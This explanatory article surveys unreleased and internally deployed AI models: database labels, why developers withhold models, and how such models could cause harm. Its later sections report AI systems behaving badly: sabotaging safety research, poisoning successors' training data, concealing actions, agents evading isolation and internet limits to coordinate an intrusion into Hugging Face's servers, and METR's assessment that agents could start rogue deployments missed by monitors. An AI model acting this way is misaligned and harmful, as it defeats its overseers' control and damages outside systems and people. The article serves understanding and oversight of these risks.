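# Unreleased and internally deployed AI models

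## What counts as unreleased or internally deployed

An unreleased AI model is a trained model that the public cannot use, whether or not its developer has announced it. Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work, rather than testing, inside the company that made it. Unreleased models are often internally deployed, since a company can use a new model to write the company's software months before customers get access. But some models appear in a research paper and are never released or deployed internally, and many models sold to the public are also used daily by the engineers who built them.

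AI developers have been withholding models from the public since at least 2020, when Google described its chatbot Meena without releasing it. Over the next two years, Google and DeepMind did the same with several large language models, including Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. Such models can now do much more work inside a company, especially on the next generation of AI. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable models of their time. They think a growing number of these systems may only ever be used there. Anyone who wants to count such models or write rules for them first has to define which ones qualify.

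Whether a model counts as released depends largely on what its developer hands over. The most it can hand over is the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and the right hardware can run the model, but the hardware can be expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the chips needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. With API access, the developer keeps the weights, and outside programmers send requests to the model through a programming interface. Hosted access without an API is narrower, because people can use the model through a website or an app but cannot build software on it. A developer that keeps the weights can monitor how people use its model and cut off their access, but it largely loses both abilities once the weights are available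 for download.

### Epoch AI's six labels

The research group Epoch AI maintains a public database of more than 3,500 machine learning models, the largest of its kind. Much of what outsiders know about release patterns comes from this database. Epoch AI sorts the models by accessibility, using six labels.

| Label | What the public can do | A model with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights (unrestricted) | Download the weights and use them freely | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 |
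| Open weights (restricted use) | Download the weights, with conditions on use | Meta's Llama 2-70B |
| Open weights (non-commercial) | Download the weights for non-commercial purposes | Mistral Large 2 |
| API access | Use the model through an API, and possibly a hosted service too | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| Hosted access (no API) | Use the model through a hosted service only | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
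| Unreleased | Nothing | DeepMind's Chinchilla |

Epoch defines the last label, "Unreleased", as "there is no way for the public to access the model". Its documentation has one field for the accessibility of a model and another for the accessibility of its training code, and all six definitions appear beside the training-code field. This looks like a layout error, because the definitions describe models, but it can mislead readers. The example value there is "Unreleased", for Llama 2-70B, whose weights anyone can download under Meta's conditions. The label refers to the training code, which Meta did not release.

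Epoch AI had also left the model accessibility field blank for 850 of 3,731 models, or 23%. A blank does not mean that a model is unreleased. OpenAI's o3-pro has no accessibility label, although it went on public sale in June 2025 and Epoch lists a release date for it. Counting every blank as a withheld model would greatly overstate the number withheld.

Some of the labels are debatable too. Epoch marks xAI's Grok 4 Heavy "Unreleased", even though the model's display name in the same row includes "web app". Under Epoch's definitions, the label should be hosted access, as it is for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Epoch also tested through a web app. The "Unreleased" label is most likely a mistake. Epoch has better grounds for giving Llama 2-34B that label, since the model never came out, although its siblings with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all have downloadable weights.

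A harder problem is that Epoch's label doesn't record how a model's status changes over time. Epoch labels o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, "API access", and gives it a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. Only by comparing the two dates can a reader see that the public could not use o3 for almost four months after it was announced. Whether Epoch changed the label at release or filled it in afterwards, the field holds only one value, so a count of "Unreleased" models in a given year leaves out those that were released later.

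The best-known summary of these data is Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. It uses an Epoch snapshot of 12 February 2026 and describes unreleased models as "accessible only to their developers or select partners". Epoch's wording does not mention partners, but it can reasonably be read to agree with Stanford HAI's, since a few chosen companies are not "the public". A model that selected outside organisations can use, but no one else outside the developer can, is under restricted access and still counts as unreleased.

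Stanford HAI charts Epoch's "notable" models by access type from 2014 to 2025. The yearly total reached 119 in 2023, then fell to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Of those 95, 45 had API access, the most common type, followed by unrestricted open weights. A companion chart shows that developers released no training code for 80 of the 95 models. Both charts use the word "unreleased", but in the second it refers to the code, so a model counted there may itself be available. Stanford HAI also explains hosted access as renting remote computing power, such as chips in Amazon's or Google's cloud, which is not what Epoch's label records.

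### Two definitions of internal deployment

None of Epoch's fields records whether a developer's own staff use a model. A separate literature covers internal use, but it has no agreed definition of it.

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as giving access to an AI system, or use of it, "exclusively" to the organisation that developed it. Under this definition, a model is no longer internally deployed once it goes on sale, even if the same engineers keep using it for the same tasks with the same permissions. Read strictly, the definition also excludes a model as soon as one partner company has access. It does include a model that staff could use but don't, because availability is enough.

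Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject the exclusivity test. For them an internally deployed model is one that a lab uses for "privileged tasks", those that materially shape its research, development or operational infrastructure. They name six:

- AI research and development
- machine learning engineering
- generating training data
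- evaluating models
- alignment and safety research
- maintaining core development and deployment infrastructure

Whether the public can also use a model makes no difference to whether it counts as internally deployed. The reason given is that the things outsiders most need to know, such as how much autonomy the model has inside the company and what controls surround it, matter equally with or without public access.

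The privileged-task test covers released models that also do privileged work inside the company, an important group that the first definition leaves out. OpenAI has said that its research team used Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug training runs for Codex releases. A fault in a model doing that job could pass into its successor, whether or not customers can also buy the model. But the test also misses some uses. A company might use a powerful unreleased model to plan its lobbying or trade on financial markets, and neither activity is on the list of privileged tasks. Charnock and colleagues answer that a model available only to its developer is very likely to do privileged work anyway. That is probably right for frontier models, but it is a prediction, and the definition does not guarantee it.

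They also propose a separate term, "unreleased models", for models available only or almost only to their developer. These pose distinct problems because outsiders can hardly assess the best of them, and so can hardly assess what a thief could do with one. Using separate terms seems better, because release and internal use are separate facts about a model, and a definition that combines them misses public models used in the training pipeline. A model that is both unreleased and internally deployed can then be called an "internal-only model".

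Three questions are enough to sort most cases.

| Model | Has the developer announced it? | Can the public use it? | Do staff use it for real work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena (Google) | Yes, in 2020 | No | Not established |
| AI co-mathematician (Google DeepMind) | Yes, in May 2026 | No | Not established |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Yes, in April 2026 | No, selected partners only | Yes |
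| Model 2 (Anthropic) | Its existence, under a stand-in name | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | Yes, in February 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Epoch labels the AI co-mathematician "Unreleased" and GPT-5.3 Codex "API access". Its definition would also put Meena, Mythos Preview and Model 2 under "Unreleased". The label would therefore cover four of the five models without showing which were deployed internally, the distinction that matters most for safety inside the company. Whether Meena and the co-mathematician were deployed internally is unknown, because a published account proves that a model existed and that researchers tested it, but not that the company deployed it internally.

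Mythos Preview is hard to classify under any of these schemes. Anthropic stated in its system card (a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) that it would not make the model generally available and would use it with a limited set of partners in a defensive cybersecurity programme. The model still had an API. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* page gives a model ID and an address for requests, but AWS offered the model only as a gated research preview. A database editor could justify "API access" based on the technology or "Unreleased" based on who may use it. "Unreleased" fits Epoch's wording better, since all six definitions concern access by the public. Anthropic has also said, in a passage that Charnock and colleagues quote, that staff used the model widely in the later stages of its development. Under the strict exclusivity test, the model would stop counting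 as internally deployed once the partners had access, but under the privileged-task test it would still count as long as it kept doing privileged tasks.

Its successors are even harder to classify. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release and gave Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic, the two are the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. The public can therefore use a product built on these weights, but not the version with fewer safeguards. Stix and colleagues can describe this case because they write about AI systems, meaning the weights together with things like prompts and retrieval databases, and they allow for an internal system with fewer safeguards than its external counterpart. A list of model names would show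 two entries without indicating that they share weights. A single label also cannot record how access to Mythos 5 changed after launch. The announcements collected on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page include one that Mythos 5 was unavailable and a later one that a set of US organisations had regained access after government approval.

### Results from models without names

In all these cases the model's name is at least known, but a company can also announce what a model has done without saying which model it was.

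Suppose a developer publishes a mathematical proof and credits it only to "an internal model". A few days later, it announces that an unreleased model, also unnamed, has found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. The developer withholds the methods so that attackers cannot use them.

Anyone with the right training could check the proof without access to the model that produced it, but outsiders would have to take the developer's word about the weaknesses unless it showed its methods to someone outside.

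Neither announcement would settle whether the developer had deployed the model internally. The weaknesses might have been found during testing. Proving theorems in pure mathematics looks like real work and would easily meet the exclusivity test, but it is not one of Charnock and colleagues' six privileged tasks.

Epoch AI's database has no good place for such models. The only field it requires in every row is the model's name, which must be unique because the database uses it to index entries. A model must also have what Epoch AI calls "reliable documentation of its existence", which a press statement might provide. The name is the harder requirement, because nobody outside the hypothetical developer could tell whether the same model produced the proof and found the weaknesses, or whether either result came from an early version of something the company would later sell. An editor who created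 a row for each announcement could enter one model twice.

The notability rules bias the record further. A model can qualify through more than 5,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million (or 1% of the most expensive model's, if that is greater), more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance or historical significance, and Epoch's staff can add others at their discretion. A withheld model has no public users, so it usually has to qualify through a paper, a benchmark score or a cost estimate, all of which require the developer to have published something. The "Unreleased" rows therefore lean towards models whose developers chose to write about them, as DeepMind did with Gopher. If that category shrinks from one year to the next, the chart can't show whether companies are withholding fewer models or writing fewer papers about the ones they withhold.

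Capability trends are affected differently, because they include only models with public scores. A model can have such scores without being released. For example, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and placed Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend. The AI co-mathematician, by contrast, is listed in Epoch's data but has no score on its general capability index. Using that index, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It said the true gap may be wider, partly because leading labs do not always release their most capable models.

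How much this kind of omission distorts a trend depends on whether the delay is constant. Suppose the best model in existence improves by *g* points a month, and the best model with public scores trails it by a fixed number of months. A chart of public scores then has the correct slope, *g*, but lags by that number of months. If the delay grows by *d* months every month, the measured slope drops to *g*(1 − *d*). For example, if the delay grew from two months to five over a year, *d* would be 0.25 and the chart would show three quarters of the real rate of progress. A shrinking delay would make progress look faster than it was. Outsiders cannot work out *d* from the database. When a withheld model is named, Epoch will date its row by publication, announcement or release, which may be months after the model's most important use.

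## Why developers announce a model and keep it back

A developer that publishes a model's results but does not release the model gives up income and free testing by outsiders, so it usually offers a reason. Six reasons are common, and several can apply to one model. The stated reason may not be the deciding one, but each reason leads to different behaviour, which outsiders can often observe.

| Reason for withholding | Evidence that would point to it |
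|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | The developer blocks the dangerous abilities in a public version and gives the full model to vetted users |
| Harmful or biased output | The developer publishes measurements of the fault, and releases the model once they improve |
| Reputation | The developer changes its mind when rivals release something, though its own model has changed little |
| Trade secrets | The developer also withholds the architecture, training data and settings |
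| Running cost | Release waits for cheaper hardware or a smaller version, or comes at a high price |
| The model is only an experiment | Staff do not rely on it, and the company sells a related model instead |

The precedent is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 while releasing only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) attributes the decision to concern that people would use the larger versions for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. OpenAI released the other three over nine months, during which it found minimal evidence of misuse.

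### Google's early models

In January 2020, Google announced Meena, a chatbot consisting of a single neural network with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, then averaged the two percentages. Including specificity lowers the scores of bots that give vague replies. A bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% for sense and 0% for specificity. Meena averaged 79%, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best of the other chatbots.

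Google did not release a demo of its chatbot Meena, citing the challenges of safety and bias. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that Google might share the trained model within months, but it never did. The researchers published little evidence of harmful output. They filtered Meena's replies for sensitive or toxic content, so they knew of the problem, but they scored the model only on sense and specificity and did not show how bad the problem was.

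Cost was another possible obstacle to releasing Meena. An engineer at the chatbot company Rasa, writing in VentureBeat, doubted that it could answer in under five seconds on typical hardware. But slow replies would hardly have prevented a small demo, and Meena's team wanted a limited release like GPT-2's. Former product manager Gaurav Nemade said in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

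The team kept working on the chatbot and renamed it LaMDA. Google's May 2021 announcement, *LaMDA*, named bias, hateful speech and misleading information as risks to minimise before the technology went into products. The largest version had 137 billion parameters and could consult a search system, a translator and a calculator. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) traced 73.2% of the model's responses about the outside world to known sources.

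For LaMDA, concern about harmful output is a much better documented reason for holding the model back than protecting trade secrets. Thoppilan and colleagues tested the model's quality and safety, and found that it still scored well below their crowd workers on safety. They warned that people could use such a model to impersonate someone's conversational style, and called their work a recipe for later products and "not the final version". They also published the number of layers, the training method and the hardware (1,024 of Google's TPU-v3 chips for 57.7 days). A company mainly guarding trade secrets would be unlikely to publish these details. Google may still have wanted to protect the weights, because without them a rival that knew the method would have to pay for its own training run.

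According to ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing*, only Google staff could use LaMDA until August 2022. Google then opened three narrow demos in an app called AI Test Kitchen. Google (2022) explained that outside feedback was the most helpful next step, and users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. Deborah Raji, who researches AI audits, objected in remarks published by Quartz that outsiders would get a skewed picture if Google controlled which prompts they could try. Google announced a full chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, only after OpenAI's ChatGPT had become a success.

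The timing of Bard's announcement suggests that concern for its reputation was part of the reason Google had kept LaMDA back. After ChatGPT appeared, CNBC reported that Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, told staff the company ran more "reputational risk" than a small startup if it gave out wrong information. Google announced Bard soon afterwards. According to Fox Business, it told reporters that there was now a lot of excitement and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Google had improved LaMDA's safety scores over the years, but the main change that winter was the competition.

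Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, gave a different account of the years before. "Ethical concerns were the single most important reason" for withholding language models such as LaMDA, Turc said, while conceding that this can sound like public relations. Turc's managers were genuinely worried about such models falling into the wrong hands, and Google was wary of using them in internal products. That wariness supports Turc's account, because fear of bad publicity does not easily explain it. Ethical concerns probably explain why Google set a high standard for release, and competition probably explains why it relaxed that standard when it did.

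Google gave its fullest reasons for withholding a model when it announced Imagen, which generates images from written descriptions. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al., 2022) reported that Imagen scored 7.27 on FID, which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones. Lower scores are better, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 scored 10.39. Google released neither the code nor a public demo, citing possible misuse for harassment and misinformation.

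The researchers also reported specific problems with the model and its data. Nearly half of Imagen's 860 million training pairs of images and text came from the public LAION dataset, in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In the researchers' own small tests, Imagen was biased towards lighter skin and tended to show people in various professions according to Western gender stereotypes. It was also worse at drawing people. Raters preferred its pictures to real photographs about 39% of the time, and about 44% of the time when images with people were excluded. This last problem is about quality more than harm, but the others are concrete enough that outsiders could have tested for them if Google had given them access.

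In November 2022, 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos as Google releases short stories* described Imagen's first public uses, one demo for imagining a city and another for making a monster. Limiting the subjects this way is consistent with the stated worries about pictures of people. Developers had to wait much longer for general access. The *‘Google Imagen’ directory*, an online bibliography, lists 2025 as the year a successor, Imagen 4, became generally available through Google's API.

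### Commercial incentives and open copies

Google's choices were typical of the period. Between 2020 and 2022, several developers built language models comparable to OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Of nine such projects, five kept their training code private, yet nearly all published their algorithms and training settings. Publishing details makes results credible and helps recruit researchers, who want others to be able to reproduce their work. It can also bring in funding and customers. But a developer may keep work private to maintain its technical lead, protect a product, avoid regulators' attention or prevent harm.

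How much of a model a company releases depends on what it sells. The chipmaker Nvidia published the code for its Megatron language model, which helps people train models on Nvidia's chips, but did not release the trained weights, which might have let them avoid training their own.

In 2022, these incentives made it reasonable to forecast that the leading developers would become more closed. The forecast has been largely accurate for weights. Even Meta, which shared the weights of its GPT-3 equivalent with outside researchers in 2022, offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through an API, according to Epoch AI's data. For public use, the forecast was largely inaccurate for several years. ChatGPT's success prompted Google to release its models, and paid access became the normal way to release a frontier model. Developers began withholding models outright again in 2026 for a more specific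 reason.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted access to selected partners for cybersecurity reasons. Its staff had already been using the model in the later stages of development. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned known Firefox vulnerabilities into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*. Engineers with no security training asked it to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had working attacks by morning.

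Anthropic gave organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in critical software. The programme, Project Glasswing, came with $100 million in usage credits, and Anthropic later extended it to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

Some people doubted the explanation. InfoQ quoted a Reddit commenter who suspected that the model was extremely expensive to run and perhaps unimpressive outside security. Others recalled GPT-2 and wondered whether announcing the model and keeping it back was just marketing.

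Anthropic's next steps help separate these explanations. It had said at the start that wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* described how the safeguards worked. Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, which cannot complete the dangerous ones. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, said the company had been deliberately conservative, so some legitimate scientific work would be diverted too. Vetted users got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

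The risk of misuse explains most of the restriction better than running cost does. The two versions should cost about the same to run, so cost cannot explain the split between them. It may have played some part in April, when Anthropic could have been short of computing power as well as safeguards. But Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models, so it evidently could charge for an expensive model once it was willing to sell one.

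Commercial motives remained, though. Fable 5 also diverts some requests connected with distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, which protects Anthropic's lead as well as the public. The theory that the warning was marketing is harder to test, since a real danger can also make a good advertisement. But the ability behind the warning was real, because Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which developers have since patched.

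A government can also force a developer to withhold a model. Anthropic attributed the interruption in access to Mythos 5 to export controls.

### Astra, Model 2 and the debate of November 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. After a short delay, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and by November Anthropic was comparing its own models with it. The same comparison uses a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, for a cybersecurity test. OpenAI already reserved unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted users, so it seems to have chosen much the same approach as Anthropic, with a limited model for the public and a more capable one for approved defenders.

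Anthropic gave a different reason for not releasing its Model 2. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. That plausibly explains why Anthropic trained the model, but the company's own risk report described "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks and heavy use for coding, agentic work and generating data. A model used this heavily is no longer only an experiment, even if it began as one. Anthropic may have no plan to release it because of cost or because a better product is in preparation, but the company has not published enough to tell.

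By late November the question had become whether to release the strongest future models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said the companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones but had struggled to make them safe enough for release. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use. Others thought the companies should stop training new ones, and several employees feared that executives would put profits first. One possible compromise was to sell products that use a model, in areas such as science and mathematics, without giving customers the model itself.

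Unnamed sources who speak to a reporter about danger may be more worried than their colleagues, so the report is better evidence that the debate existed than of how many people held each view. Neither company, in its quoted reply, disputed that there was a debate. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

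### Does withholding prevent harm?

The argument for keeping a model back holds only if releasing it would add to the danger, rivals cannot match it soon, and someone uses the time gained to make the eventual arrival of such models safer. If any of these conditions fails, the public goes without the model's benefits and gets little protection in return.

Whether release adds danger depends on the model. GPT-2 is weak evidence that it does, since OpenAI found little misuse as it released larger versions. Mythos-class models are stronger evidence. Axios reported that one took only 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows vulnerability that was already public. Many users take far longer than that to install a fix. The form of release also matters, since Anthropic can reliably divert dangerous requests to Fable 5 only while it keeps the weights private.

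The premise about rivals has become much harder to defend. Meta shared OPT-175B, a model similar in size to GPT-3, with outside researchers about two years after OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private. By 2026, open-weight models trailed by only four months on Epoch AI's index, a gap of 8 points, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The two figures measure different things, but they show clearly enough that the lag has shortened. A withheld model with ordinary abilities for its date would have an open competitor within months.

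Open models may take longer than four months to match Mythos Preview, because its cybersecurity scores were about seven months ahead of the trend. If open models trail the trend in cybersecurity by four months, as they do in general, they would match it after about eleven months, in March 2027. This is a rough estimate, and a single strong open model could prove it wrong. Closed rivals moved faster. OpenAI was already worried about Astra's cyber abilities in August, four months after Anthropic's announcement. But a rival that adds safeguards and doesn't release its model's weights does not undo the benefit of withholding the way a downloadable model would.

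Withholding a model can also hasten the copies it is meant to delay. Meta justified releasing OPT-175B partly by arguing that restricted access kept researchers from studying the faults of large models. BigScience, a research collaboration, released its model BLOOM in 2022 with the stated aim of extending full access beyond a few industrial laboratories. A staged release can also fail if the weights leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and its weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). After that, keeping Imagen closed could do little to stop people from making abusive pictures with other software.

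Rivals do sometimes cooperate. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, trained a model like GPT-2 and followed OpenAI's release schedule out of respect for its colleagues there, although it did not agree that the risks justified the delay. This would be a poor basis for expecting restraint now, because it was a courtesy between researchers over a model with little commercial value at the time.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recounts that OpenAI hoped to use GPT-2's delay to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It recommends outside audits during a staged release, with a neutral board choosing who gets early access, because auditors the developer picks may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Google's tightly controlled demos fell well short of this recommendation.

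Project Glasswing has a more definite use for the time, because once its members repair a flaw, later models cannot exploit it on updated machines. How much this helps depends on whether the repairs reach users. A commenter quoted by InfoQ expected hundreds of millions of embedded devices, the small computers inside other equipment, to run vulnerable software more or less forever because they are hard to upgrade. Extra months of patching make little difference to those devices unless their owners update or replace them.

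## Whether a model can do harm before it is released

The case for withholding a model assumes that the danger begins when the public gets access. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* disputed this in January 2025. METR is a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models. Stix and colleagues made a longer version of the case three months later. Together, the two works make this argument:

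1. A developer uses its strongest models itself before anyone outside can.
2. Inside the company, those models can have wider permissions and fewer safeguards than the ones customers get.
3. Outsiders cannot see how the company uses them or what precautions it takes.
4. Testing a model just before its public release therefore comes too late to prevent some of the harm.

Testing before sale works for cars and toys because the customer is the person most at risk. METR thinks powerful AI is more like a dangerous pathogen, which a laboratory must keep secure long before it has a product to sell. METR still wants tests before release, because they can prevent outsiders from misusing a model through an API. If the third premise is true, nobody outside the company can tell whether its precautions are good enough, although the premise itself adds no danger.

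In 2025 much of this was a forecast. Stix and colleagues wrote that there was no public evidence on whether companies used their internal systems with little scrutiny. Company disclosures and outside investigations have since provided some evidence.

### Four routes to harm

The simplest way an unreleased model could do harm is through theft. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. METR points out that this risk is hard to reverse. A company can stop misuse of an API by closing it, but a trained model is still worth stealing after all work on it has stopped. METR concedes that keeping a model's existence secret provides some security.

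Employees could also misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons. METR gives the example of an image generator that has no safeguards and can make a realistic photograph of any scene. People who don't know that such a model exists are easier to fool because they have less reason to be suspicious of pictures.

A company can supervise a few thousand trained employees far more easily than the public, because it knows who they are, can log what they do and can dismiss them. That probably makes ordinary misuse rarer inside the company, but only if it applies its safeguards there. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed it earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. The lapse weakens the claim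 that insiders are watched more closely, though it is not evidence that any contractor sought a weapon. Supervising staff also gives no protection if the people in charge misuse the model.

A third danger is that the model itself may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Stix and colleagues worry most about "scheming" models, which do so covertly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause harm, including doing safety research badly on purpose, hiding weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, and poisoning the data that trains its successors. A successor with the same fault might then do more of the company's work, with fewer people checking it. Anthropic notes that accidental mistakes in high-stakes work could have similar effects. It considers serious harm very unlikely if people review a model's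 work closely, but "highly plausible" if models routinely do the work of senior engineers with little oversight.

Internal use also helps safety researchers, who need access to a strong model to find its faults before customers do. METR accepts this, and wants developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier. But sabotage could do the most damage in safety research, and two of Anthropic's eight pathways directly concern that research. The benefit depends on whether people can check the research without relying on the model that did it.

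The last route is a company gaining power without outsiders noticing. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, the company with the best model can improve it fastest and extend its lead. Stix and colleagues fear that such a company could gain enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions before governments knew what it had. This is the most speculative of the four routes, because it requires AI to speed up research a great deal and the company to keep the results largely secret.

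### Model 2 and Anthropic's misalignment ratings

Anthropic's February report covers all the company's models, including those it runs only internally. It confirms the first premise for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic deployed internally before release, as it had with its other frontier models.

The second report, published on 14 August 2026, covers the period up to 15 July and provides a stronger case. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, although Axios reported that the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic used both models heavily. Vetted partners could also use Mythos 5, but only Anthropic could use Model 2, its strongest model. Of the work Anthropic gave the two models, generating data is the most worrying if the data trains later models, because a fault could then spread directly to them.

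Competition may shorten the time before a model is released. Anthropic began selling a model of the same class as Mythos Preview only two months after announcing Mythos Preview. But Stix and colleagues argue that competition can also lead companies to release less, because a company that can automate its own research may gain more by keeping its best model than by selling it. Model 2 fits that prediction, though Anthropic has not given this as its reason. Even a short period before release may be long enough for serious harm, since the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July needed only a few days.

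In February, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low but not negligible". In April it still called the risk from Mythos Preview very low, but higher than before. The company had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and earlier versions had occasionally concealed what they were doing. By August Anthropic had raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to SiliconANGLE, three Anthropic models, one of them unreleased, had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

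These ratings are Anthropic's judgements about its own models, but the company had little to gain from raising this one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credited the company with revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose. A company that published less would look safer, so the higher rating is poor evidence that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals.

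### METR's study of four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR made a broader assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving.

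METR examined whether agents could start a rogue deployment, in which a group of agents runs on its own without people's knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could get past the safeguards). The evidence came from METR's own tests, information from the companies, published research and an exercise inside Anthropic in which testers probed its defences.

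METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. If they had the opportunity, the companies' monitoring could have missed a small one. On motive, The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. The agents lacked the means to make a rogue deployment highly robust, so they probably could not have sustained one against a serious effort to find it and shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

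The study's terms favoured the companies. Any company could withdraw without METR disclosing it, so readers cannot know whether another company did so. Participants could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that it needed good relations with the companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but the other terms make it more likely that METR understated problems than that it exaggerated them.

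METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. On 5 December, METR named Amazon and the original four companies as partners in its pilot assessments, but its home page featured no second report.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that developers share, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company first described them as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI (2026) clarified on 28 July that the "pre-release" model was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release.

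The internal model drove the principal attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behaviour together, reached the same conclusion. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt (2026) attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' headline of 21 July, which blamed one model, was therefore nearly right, although two took part.

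OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, leaving messages for one another and searching for answers online. Greenblatt reported that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the AI tools it hosts, according to TechCentral.ie, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

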